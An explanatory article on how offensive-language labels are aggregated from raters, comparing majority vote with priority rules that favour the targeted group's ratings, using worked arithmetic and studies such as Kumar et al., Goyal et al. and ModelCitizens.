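# Giving priority to targeted groups' ratings when labelling offensive text

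## How are offensiveness labels made, and how does majority vote drop a small group's ratings?

Online platforms use programs called offensive-language classifiers to find insults, threats and hate speech among more comments than people could read. These classifiers learn from texts that people, called raters, have already judged. Developers combine the raters' judgements of each text into a single verdict or score, called its label. The procedure for combining them is called an aggregation rule. The usual rule is majority vote, in which the label is the verdict that most of the raters gave.

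Many offensive texts demean, stereotype or attack a social group, called the text's targeted group. Raters who belong to that group are ingroup raters for the text, and all other raters are outgroup raters. For example, a Christian woman is an ingroup rater for a post that mocks women but an outgroup rater for one that mocks Muslims.

Several researchers have proposed giving ingroup raters more influence over a label than their numbers alone would. An aggregation rule that does this is a priority rule. It differs from a rule that labels a text offensive if any rater objects, which lets the most offended rater decide whether or not the text targets that rater's group.

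### From a comment to a moderation decision

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, built a dataset that several later studies reuse. They gathered 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020. Harmless comments far outnumber harmful ones on most sites, so a random sample would have been an expensive way to find the harmful ones. Instead, they ran the comments through Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Their final set of 107,620 comments draws more heavily from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most.

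One of these comments is a tweet that calls its addressee "a weirdo making memes online all day". Five people rated it on a scale from 0 ("Not at all toxic") to 4 ("Extremely toxic"). Two of them gave it a 3, and the others gave it a 2, a 1 and a 0. ("Toxic" was the researchers' choice of word. In a pilot, people had understood it more broadly than "offensive" or "hateful".)

Kumar and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if the median of its five ratings, the middle one when they are put in order, was 2 ("Moderately toxic") or higher. The tweet's ratings in order are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so its label is "toxic". With five raters, this rule amounts to a majority vote on whether the comment is at least moderately toxic, and here the vote was three to two. If the rater who chose 2 had chosen 1, the tweet would not have been labelled toxic. Kumar and colleagues also considered using the highest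 rating, but found that a single outlier often inflated it.

A developer then trains a classifier on many such pairs of text and label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical procedure, in which the training data contain only the combined label. For this tweet, the classifier would get the label "toxic" but no record that two people disagreed. When given a new comment, the classifier returns a score. Whoever runs the site picks a threshold and decides what to do with comments above it, such as deleting them or queueing them for a human moderator. Kumar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 when they tested Perspective. Even among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, their raters' label matched the classifier's verdict only 51% of the time. They thought such scores were better suited to ranking comments or informing moderators than to removing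 comments outright.

Perspective shows how widely one set of labels can be used. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Jigsaw did not document who had rated its training data, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The service stays active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Such labels also influence the safety training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hartmann and colleagues found that developers had used Perspective scores to remove text from training data and to grade the finished models. Developers can also use human ratings more directly. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,095 people's ratings of chatbot responses and found that keeping every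 rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating.

### Who the raters were

Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each $1 for a survey that took about 13 minutes. Participants rated comments in blocks of 20, and the same five people rated every comment in a block. They saw each comment without the conversation around it.

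The survey also asked raters about their gender, age, race, sexual orientation, religion, politics and education, and whether they were parents. It asked whether they thought technology is good for people's lives, whether they thought toxic content is a problem and who should deal with it, and whether they had witnessed or been a target of it. Later researchers keep returning to the dataset because of these answers. Of the raters, 52% were women, 16% identified as LGBTQ+ and 29% belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

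The dataset describes the rater but does not identify the group that a comment targets, so it does not directly show which raters were ingroup raters. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted the targeted group with a second model that they trained on other data, because they knew of no single dataset with detailed rater demographics, individual ratings and target labels.

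Kumar and colleagues chose to use five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. With five ratings, 78% of the comments came within 10% of their ten-person average, and each further rater added little. This is a sensible way to choose the number of raters if the aim is to estimate the average of the pool, but five ratings can still miss what a small part of the pool thinks.

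### Disagreement as error

Majority vote works well when each item has one correct label, each rater is more likely than not to choose it, and raters make mistakes independently. Under these conditions, five raters who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority 94% of the time, and a larger panel will do better still. These assumptions are reasonable for a question such as whether a photograph shows a bus.

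In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe majority vote as the standard way to settle disagreement between raters. They call its use on contested questions the "noisy sensor" fallacy. Majority vote is still common in toxicity datasets, according to *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026).

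Majority vote becomes a problem when ratings differ by group. In an invented example, 80% of the targeted group (the ingroup) and 30% of everyone else (the outgroup) find a text offensive. A panel of five ingroup raters would label it offensive 94% of the time, and a panel of five outgroup raters 16% of the time. If the five are instead drawn at random from a pool that is 13% ingroup, the chance that any one rater finds the text offensive is 0.13 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.3, or 36.5%, and the chance of an "offensive" label is 26%. Because 36.5% is below half, adding more raters only makes a "not offensive" label more likely. The label is therefore a poor guide to what the ingroup thinks, though this does not prove the ingroup right about the text.

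Raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments in the Kumar data, but that figure includes pairs of neighbouring ratings such as 1 and 2, and the researchers had deliberately picked contested comments. Gordon and colleagues, who reuse the data and count any rating of 1 or more as toxic, put disagreement between raters at 35.9%. Some of that will be carelessness or personal taste, but some follows group lines. With other recorded traits held constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters.

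### What random sampling does to a small group

Suppose a group makes up 13% of the pool, roughly the share of Black people in the US population, and each text goes to five raters drawn at random. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.87 to the fifth power, or 49.8%. About half of all texts would therefore get no ratings from the group, and no aggregation rule can supply the missing ratings.

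The chance of exactly *k* ingroup raters is C(5, *k*) × 0.13^*k* × 0.87^(5−*k*), where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. For three, four and five ingroup raters, this gives 1.66%, 0.12% and 0.004%, so the group forms a majority on about 1.8% of texts. Another 48% of texts have one or two ingroup raters, whose label can win only if outgroup raters choose it too.

The same calculation for other group sizes, again with five raters per text:

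| Group's share of the pool | No ingroup rater | One or two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 13% | 49.8% | 48.4% | 1.8% |
| 16% | 41.8% | 55.0% | 3.2% |
| 29% | 18.0% | 66.9% | 15.0% |

Three of these rows correspond to groups in the Kumar data: non-binary raters at 1%, LGBTQ+ raters at 16%, and racial and ethnic minorities at 29%. The last figure combines all racial and ethnic minorities, so each one's share is smaller. If raters were assigned at random, non-binary raters would be the majority on about one comment in the entire dataset. The same five people rated each block of 20 comments, so a group with no rater on one comment had none on the other 19.

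A bigger panel solves only part of the problem. With 11 raters per text, the 13% group would be absent from 22% of texts instead of half, but it would hold a majority on only 0.12%. Strong ratings from a minority of the panel do not change the result either. If two ingroup raters give a text a 4 and three outgroup raters give it a 0, the median is 0, as it would be if those two had also given it a 0.

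### Whose ratings do the labels match?

The arithmetic assumes a random draw and a sharp split between groups. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used real data to measure how closely each rater agreed with the majority label on the texts that person had rated. They took eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets: one on hate speech, one on positive or negative sentiment, and six on emotions such as anger and disgust. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

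Some raters agreed with the majority label far more than others did. On disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and on sentiment more than 450 of 1,481 raters agreed about as poorly. The researchers point out that low agreement can mean a rater was inattentive or misunderstood the task, so they also checked whether agreement varied by social group. They could do this only for the sentiment data, where raters had described themselves. Kappa averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. The gaps by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

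This is modest evidence that aggregation can favour one group's view. The gap of 0.05 is small next to the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26, so many Black raters agreed with the majority more than many White raters did. The task was to label sentiment, not offensiveness, and the researchers did not single out texts about Black people, where one would expect a larger gap if lived experience matters. Each rater's own vote helped set the majority label, which raises everyone's agreement with it. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the gap to the scarcity of Black raters in typical pools, which fits the arithmetic, but comparing averages does not test that explanation.

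### Training on every rating

A small group's ratings can still be lost from a classifier's output even if it is trained on every individual rating instead of the majority vote. Training adjusts the model to match the ratings as closely as possible overall, and Gordon and colleagues explain that a model does this best by predicting the largest group's opinions.

Suppose that every ingroup rater gives a text a 4, every outgroup rater gives it a 0, and the group is again 13% of the pool. A model that receives only the text must return one number for all of them. If training penalises the squared distance between prediction and rating, the best number is the average, 0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.52, which is far below the cutoff of 2. If training penalises the plain distance, the best number is the median, which is 0 whatever the ingroup's ratings are. Even with the average, a moderator could not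 recover the ingroup's view from the score, because the model would also return 0.52 for a text that 52% of all raters found slightly toxic and nobody found worse.

The makeup of the rater pool also affects a model's predictions, and the usual checks can miss the effect. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split evenly between people who are quicker and slower to call a tweet offensive, then trained classifiers on unaggregated ratings from pools with too many of the slower type. The predicted probabilities differed from the population's true rate, and the error grew as the two types became less alike. The F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier's yes-or-no labels match the correct ones, barely changed. A model with a separate output for each rater can still follow the majority if the developer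 averages those outputs. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that such a model matched the majority label about 70% of the time on disputed posts in one hate-speech dataset, as did models trained on majority labels or on the split of votes.

Eckman and colleagues adjusted their skewed pools by duplicating ratings from the under-represented type of rater until the mix matched the population. This corrected the probabilities for offensive language, but the results were unstable for hate speech, which is rarer. The method corrects for bad sampling, so a group that makes up 13% of the population would get 13% of the weight.

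## Which rules give a targeted group's ratings priority, and what label does each produce?

Suppose ten people decide whether to flag a text as offensive. Three are ingroup raters (*m* = 3), and two of them flag it (*a* = 2). The other seven are outgroup raters (*n* = 7), and one of them flags it (*b* = 1).

### Counting and weighting votes

Under majority vote, the label is "offensive" if (*a* + *b*) / (*m* + *n*) is more than one half. In the example, this fraction is 3/10, so the label is "not offensive". *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority. In another 27, extra raters settled disagreements. Nine excluded any text on which raters disagreed, a rule that would exclude the example.

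A weighted vote counts each ingroup rater as *w* votes, so the flagged share becomes (*wa* + *b*) / (*wm* + *n*). In the example, this is (2*w* + 1) / (3*w* + 7), which exceeds one half only when *w* is greater than 5. Doubling the ingroup's votes raises the share to only 0.38. The required weight is high because the ingroup favours flagging by one vote, while the outgroup opposes it by five. If all three ingroup raters had flagged the text, any weight above 5/3 would have produced a majority for flagging.

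Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, propose a weighted average of this kind. A message gets a score between 0 and 1 for each reader or group of readers, based on how far those readers think it breaks social norms and how much stress it causes them. The overall score is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights that add up to 1. A developer may raise the weights of people the message directly targets, but the proposal does not set the size of the increase.

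Some weighting methods have the opposite effect because they estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves and give less weight to people who often disagree with the consensus. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested several of these methods on simulated raters, 80% from one group and 20% from another. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the methods became worse at recovering the smaller group's view. The researchers' own model estimates a separate label for each group.

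### Fixing each group's share

Another rule gives the two groups equal weight, however many raters each has. The score is the average of their flagged shares, (*a*/*m* + *b*/*n*) / 2. In the example, the shares are 0.67 and 0.14, which average 0.40, so the label is still "not offensive". This is equivalent to a weighted vote with *w* = *n*/*m*, about 2.3 here.

A developer can also reserve seats for the ingroup on a panel of fixed size. If the ingroup has *s* of *k* seats and each seat counts as its group's average, the score is (*s* × *a*/*m* + (*k* − *s*) × *b*/*n*) / *k*. If the ingroup has nine of twelve seats, the example scores 0.54 and the label becomes "offensive". Eight seats give 0.49, just too low for that label.

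Gordon and colleagues use reserved seats in jury learning, a method that predicts individual raters' verdicts and lets a chosen panel decide. They average the panel's predicted scores on the 0-to-4 toxicity scale and label the text "toxic" if the average is above 1. They describe an imaginary news-sharing site that gives four of its twelve jury seats to whichever group an article concerns. If outgroup raters filled the other eight, the example text would score 0.32 and would not be labelled toxic.

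Drawing individual people for the seats makes the result depend partly on chance. Suppose a panel has nine ingroup and three outgroup raters, drawn at random from large groups that flag the text at the example's rates. A majority of the panel would flag the text 49% of the time, and the panel would tie another 24%. Gordon and colleagues reduce this randomness by drawing many panels and using the median result.

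The share of seats that a group needs also depends on how the panel decides. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) reused the Kumar data, which also record whether each rater wanted a comment removed. They simulated pools of moderators with different demographics and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group was removed. When one randomly chosen moderator decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were worse protected than other users until they made up about 40% of the pool, compared with roughly 70% when a majority of five decided. The 70% figure is less certain because the researchers had to estimate many missing ratings. The simulation kept the same mix of moderators for every comment, so it does not test a rule that reserves seats according to the comment's target.

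### Letting one group or one rater decide

The strongest priority rule ignores outgroup ratings and labels a text "offensive" if more than half of the ingroup raters flagged it (*a*/*m* > 1/2). Two of the three ingroup raters flagged the example, so its label is "offensive". *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 6,822 posts. Three ingroup and three outgroup raters scored each post from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a post as toxic if its ingroup score was above 3. They used these labels as the correct answers when training and testing classifiers.

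Two other rules ignore who the target is. One labels a text offensive if a majority of any group flags it, that is, if the larger of *a*/*m* and *b*/*n* is more than one half. The other labels it offensive if even one rater flags it, that is, if *a* + *b* is at least 1. Both rules label the example offensive. They are most-offended-rater rules because the person or group most inclined to object determines the label.

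Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, used the single-rater version. Three volunteers rated each of 21,000 tweets, and the number of toxic tweets depended heavily on the rule:

| Raters required | Toxic tweets | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9,255 | 44% |
| At least two | 4,424 | 21% |
| All three | 1,490 | 7% |

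The researchers chose the one-rater rule because they thought a post should be flagged if it makes anyone uncomfortable. They considered the rule useful for alerting human moderators but risky for systems that act against tweets automatically.

Even this rule can leave out the targeted group's view. Only five of the 42 volunteers were Black, so if tweets were assigned at random, about two-thirds would have had no Black rater.

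### When outgroup raters object more

Now suppose the text contains a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted as a friendly or neutral term among themselves. Only one of the three ingroup raters flags it, but five of the seven outgroup raters do. Suvarna and colleagues call it amplified harm when outgroup raters see harm in a text that ingroup raters consider harmless. The first example shows the reverse, which they call missed harm.

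The table shows the flagged share and the label that each rule gives the two texts. For the "any group's majority" rule, it shows the higher of the two groups' shares.

| Rule | First text (2 of 3 ingroup, 1 of 7 outgroup) | Reclaimed slur (1 of 3 ingroup, 5 of 7 outgroup) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.30, not offensive | 0.60, offensive |
| Weighted vote, *w* = 6 | 0.52, offensive | 0.44, not offensive |
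| Equal weight per group | 0.40, not offensive | 0.52, offensive |
| Nine of twelve seats | 0.54, offensive | 0.43, not offensive |
| Ingroup majority alone | 0.67, offensive | 0.33, not offensive |
| Any group's majority | 0.67, offensive | 0.71, offensive |
| Any single rater | 3 flags, offensive | 6 flags, offensive |

Giving each group equal weight produces the same labels as majority vote for both texts, because the more united group then decides the label, and in both examples that is the outgroup. A little priority may therefore change the score without changing the label. The weight needed to change the label also varies by text. Any *w* above 3 changes the reclaimed slur's label to not offensive, while the first text's label changes only when *w* is above 5.

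### Why priority is not a veto

A priority rule can add or remove a flag. In the table, ingroup majority adds one to the first text and removes one from the second.

A most-offended-rater rule flags every text that majority vote flags, and sometimes more, because a text flagged by most raters has been flagged by at least one. A rule that flags a text when a majority of any group flags it also can only add flags. The overall share of raters who flag a text is an average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size, so it cannot exceed one half unless at least one group's share does. Neither rule can therefore remove the flag from a reclaimed slur that most raters flagged.

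Giving a targeted group's ratings priority is also different from favouring whichever raters are outnumbered. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) collected three ratings of each tweet as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and used the least common rating as the label. This method would give the two examples above the same labels as ingroup majority, since three of ten raters flagged the first text and four of ten declined to flag the second. The match is a coincidence, because if all three flags on the first text had come from outgroup raters, the least common rating would still be "offensive", even though no ingroup rater had objected.

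### Who is the target, and who is a member?

Every priority rule requires someone to identify the targeted group first, and people often disagree about which group that is. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) measured agreement among student raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the targeted group and 0.56 for toxicity. The same paper reports an alpha of 0.50 for the targeted group in an earlier dataset, Social Bias Frames.

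Fleisig and colleagues trained their model for predicting a comment's targets on Social Bias Frames. On 100 comments they had labelled by hand, the model named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly matched them for 81%. A wrong target gives priority to the wrong people's ratings, so these errors would carry over into the labels.

Someone must also decide which targets should get priority. The targets in Fleisig and colleagues' test included Syrians, teenagers and people who are racist. Few supporters of priority rules would want racists to decide whether a text attacking racism is offensive.

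A rule must also define who counts as a member of the targeted group. Suvarna and colleagues relied on self-identification and recruited raters to match the group each post targeted. Their eight groups include both Latinos and Mexicans, so a Cuban American who identifies as Latino but not as Mexican would be an outgroup rater for a post about Mexicans, even if the post uses a stereotype that is often applied to Cubans too.

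A developer cannot apply a priority rule to old ratings without knowing which groups the raters belonged to, and for many existing datasets it is too late to ask them. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets reported nothing about raters' demographics, and only six mentioned sexual orientation.

### How many members must rate a text?

If only one ingroup rater sees a text, the "ingroup majority" is just that person's rating. This would be common when raters are assigned at random. If a group makes up 13% of the rater pool and each text gets five raters, 74% of the texts with any ingroup rater would have exactly one.

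A developer wants to know the group mean, which *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) defines as the expected rating among raters in that group. Three ingroup raters provide only a rough estimate of it. If 40% of a group would flag a text, a majority of three randomly chosen members will flag it 35% of the time. With 11 members, a majority will still flag it 25% of the time.

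Ivey and colleagues give more optimistic figures. In their simulation, five ratings per item were enough to recover a group's view with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of raters. A group that made up 10% needed more than 15 ratings per item. In both cases, only one or two of those ratings came from the group. But the simulation assumed that all members of a group agree unless they are answering carelessly, and that the two groups differ on only a fifth of items. Real groups are more divided, so they would probably need more raters.

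*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) used real datasets to study how many raters are needed to tell whether a disagreement follows group lines. Its estimates became more reliable with more raters per item, but improved little beyond about 20. Few datasets have close to that many. Recruiting a set number of ingroup raters for each text, as Suvarna and colleagues did, is cheaper than enlarging a random panel until it includes enough of them. A developer who cannot do this needs to set a minimum number of ingroup ratings and a fallback, such as majority vote, for texts that fall short.

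### Texts with several targets

One post in Suvarna and colleagues' dataset tells women not to wear a hijab and calls it a symbol of oppression. The dataset lists Muslims as the post's target. A Muslim man therefore counts as an ingroup rater and a non-Muslim woman as an outgroup rater, even though the post is also about women.

This choice can decide the label. Imagine that two Muslim women, one Muslim man, three non-Muslim women and four non-Muslim men rate the post, and only the two Muslim women flag it. Ingroup majority then gives different results for different definitions of the ingroup:

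| Who counts as the ingroup | Ingroup raters who flag the post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 2 of 3 | Offensive |
| Women | 2 of 5 | Not offensive |
| Anyone who is Muslim or a woman | 2 of 6 | Not offensive |
| Muslim women | 2 of 2 | Offensive |

Fleisig and colleagues combine the groups, so anyone in at least one of them counts. This is simple, but it can recreate the problem priority was meant to solve, because the larger targeted group can outvote the smaller one. In the example, the non-Muslim women help outvote the two Muslim women. The researchers found that their model predicted individual ratings about equally well for texts with up to four targets, but this does not show that combining the groups selects the right people.

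Counting only people who belong to every targeted group avoids this, but there may be very few of them. Gordon and colleagues' system can reserve a panel seat for a Black woman, for example. But when they asked online moderators to design panels, they had to drop an average of 4% of the seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits.

A rule can also easily leave out a group by accident. Gordon and colleagues' sample code reserves six seats for women if a tweet contains "#metoo". If the tweet doesn't contain "#metoo" but does contain "#blm", the code reserves them for Black raters. A tweet with both hashtags would therefore have six seats reserved for women and none for Black raters.

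A third option is to flag the text if a majority of raters in any one targeted group find it offensive. This keeps larger groups from outvoting smaller ones, but it applies a most-offended-rater rule to the targeted groups, so a text that mentions more groups has more chances to be flagged.

Texts that set one group against another are harder still. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may struggle with a text stating that members of one group hurt another. Suppose a post says that a religious community mistreats gay people. Four of five raters from the community flag it as a stereotype, but only one of five gay raters does, because the others see it as a fair complaint. Combining all ten ratings produces a tie. Flagging the post if either group objects, or giving priority to the group it accuses, would suppress a complaint that most of the gay raters considered acceptable.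 Giving priority to the group it describes as victims would leave the accusation up. A separate label for each group, as in Ivey and colleagues' model, would record the conflict, but a moderator would still have to choose between the labels.

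## Do members of targeted groups rate differently from other people?

A priority rule changes a label only when ingroup and outgroup raters disagree about the text. Two research teams in the United States have collected ratings from both groups, and in both datasets the groups agree about most texts. When they disagree, the outgroup raters often see more harm than the ingroup raters do.

### Three pools of raters

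Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. The researchers took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments on news articles. They chose them so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings.

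Raters called each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic", which the researchers scored from −2 to 1. They also judged whether it was an insult, a threat, profanity or an identity attack, meaning a hateful comment about someone's identity. The table shows each pool's odds of giving a harsher rating divided by the control pool's, so a value of 1 means no difference. The paper reports the inverse of these ratios.

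| Judgement | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

With so many ratings, even tiny differences are statistically significant. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic and the LGBTQ pool's odds of doing so were 1.04 times as high, the LGBTQ pool would have called 20.6% toxic.

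Kumar and colleagues found a far larger ratio, 1.64, for LGBTQ+ raters in their own data. Screening may explain part of the difference. Goyal and colleagues' raters had to answer 50 practice questions, with an explanation after each mistake, and get at least 75% right before they could join a pool. A test like this pushes everyone towards one definition of toxicity. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer to them.

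The ratios are also weak evidence of how people rate texts that target their own group. Every pool rated every comment, so about two-thirds of the comments the African American pool rated came from the other two parts of the sample. A comment may also mention a group without targeting it.

### Where the pools disagreed

Two groups of raters can have similar overall averages and still disagree on individual comments, because the disagreements can cancel out. The mean toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools did so on 12.5%.

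Raters from the targeted groups were sometimes less likely than control raters to call a comment toxic, and sometimes more likely. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims were white. All of the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. These are extreme cases, which the researchers picked from the hundred largest gaps in ratings.

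The control pool was somewhat more often the harsher one in these disputes. Its average rating was on the toxic side for 7.2% of comments, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. In disputes with the LGBTQ pool, the figures were 6.6% and 5.3%. The paper is unclear about what these are percentages of, but they are probably shares of all 25,500 comments, because each pair adds up to nearly the total share of disputed comments. If so, the control pool was harsher in about 60% of its disputes with African American raters and 55% of those with LGBTQ raters.

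Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each pool's score comes from only five people. If half of all people would call a comment toxic and half would call it not toxic, whatever their group, two panels of five would still differ by a point or more 11% of the time. If only 20% would call it toxic, the figure would be about 4%. Goyal and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same pool, so it is unclear how much of the 12% reflects identity.

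They found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap, and they recommend using ingroup raters for such comments. The pattern fits their view that identity matters most when a text concerns it. Another possible explanation is that comments about race or sexuality divide raters within every pool, which would also produce more large gaps by chance.

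### Classifiers trained on each pool

Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, each on the share of one pool that had called a comment toxic. They tested the copies and Perspective on three existing datasets. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

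| Classifier | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control ratings | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ ratings | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American ratings | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Of the three new classifiers, the one trained on LGBTQ ratings did best on two test sets and worst on the third. The one trained on African American ratings did the reverse. The researchers' ingroup raters had not labelled the test sets, so a high score does not mean that a classifier reflects a targeted group's views.

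The paper concludes that a small dataset from ingroup raters can produce a better classifier than a larger dataset from randomly assigned raters. Its main evidence is the HateCheck results. But all three new classifiers beat Perspective on HateCheck, including the one trained on control ratings, so the raters' identities cannot explain the whole advantage.

Classifiers often mistake harmless comments that contain identity words for toxic ones. In a further test, LGBTQ ratings reduced this problem for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly for "gay", compared with control ratings. African American ratings reduced it for "muslim" but made it worse for "gay" and "queer", so a developer could not assume that ratings from one minority would reduce the problem for another.

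### Matching raters to the target

Suvarna and colleagues matched raters to targets more closely by having three members of the targeted group and three outsiders label each post in their ModelCitizens dataset. The posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. All 828 raters lived in the United States. Ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of the 6,822 posts.

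Most of these disagreements were amplified harm, in which only the outgroup raters considered the post toxic. In missed harm, only the ingroup raters did. Amplified harm was clearly more common than missed harm for posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. The two were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, and missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people.

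All the posts were machine-generated, so none was written for a real audience. The researchers took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of text about minorities. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent hostile and harmless Reddit conversations around these statements, and kept 4,302 of the results as further posts. The dataset therefore has far fewer distinct statements than posts. The invented conversations reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

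Raters scored how "toxic, offensive or harmful" a comment was to the named community, so outgroup raters were guessing how other people would react. Amplified harm therefore means that outsiders overestimated the group's objections, though they may not have been more offended themselves. A man who finds a joke about women harmless might still give it a high score because he expects women to object, but a low one if asked for his own opinion.

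Chance also affects how often panels of three disagree. If 20% of each group would flag a text, a panel from one group and a panel from the other would reach different majority verdicts 19% of the time. If 40% would flag it, they would differ 46% of the time. A disagreement rate of 27.5% would therefore not be surprising even if the two groups had identical views. The imbalance between amplified and missed harm is better evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce both equally often. The ratings also differed significantly between the groups, though only weakly for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

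### Do ingroup labels make a better classifier?

Suvarna and colleagues trained three classifiers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, each on a different version of the labels. They then tested each classifier on 669 held-out posts, counting the ingroup labels as correct.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
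| Outgroup | 72.3% | 484 |
| Both groups pooled | 74.9% | 501 |
| Ingroup | 75.2% | 503 |

The paper argues that ingroup labels give a more reliable signal, and that pooling them with other labels weakens it. But the gap between ingroup and pooled labels is 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts. Retraining the same model with its examples in a different order could easily change the result by more than that. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer ingroup labels to pooled ones, even though the test favours ingroup labels by treating them as the correct answers.

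The similarity makes sense because a pooled label can differ from the ingroup's only where the two groups disagree. Half of the pooled ratings also come from ingroup raters. Most random panels would contain a much smaller share, so the result does not show that ordinary majority vote would do as well.

The 19-post gap between ingroup and outgroup labels is more convincing but still uncertain. If those two classifiers labelled about 100 of the posts differently, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

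The classifier trained on ingroup labels, called LlamaCitizen, also beat every existing system the researchers tried. The best of these was OpenAI's o4-mini, with 69.7%. Perspective scored 58.6%, slightly less than a program would score by always answering "not toxic", since about 60% of the posts are harmless. But the classifier trained on outgroup labels also beat all the existing systems, so most of LlamaCitizen's lead over them could come from training on similar posts, regardless of who rated them.

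LlamaCitizen also did better than the original Llama on three other datasets, with an average F1 score of 68.0 compared with 64.7. Suvarna and colleagues do not report how classifiers trained on outgroup or pooled labels did on those datasets.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Outgroup raters may rate a harmless text as harmful because they misread the way its author writes. For example, African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and people who do not speak it can mistake friendly or neutral remarks for rude ones.

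The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises. Classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In an experiment, raters who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so some of the bias came from the rating process. But the experiment changed what raters knew about the author and did not test whether African American raters would have judged the tweets differently.

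Current language models have a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in Standard American English. The average gap was 0.091 points, much smaller than the 0.774-point penalty in ratings of professional tone. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model may therefore keep the bias.

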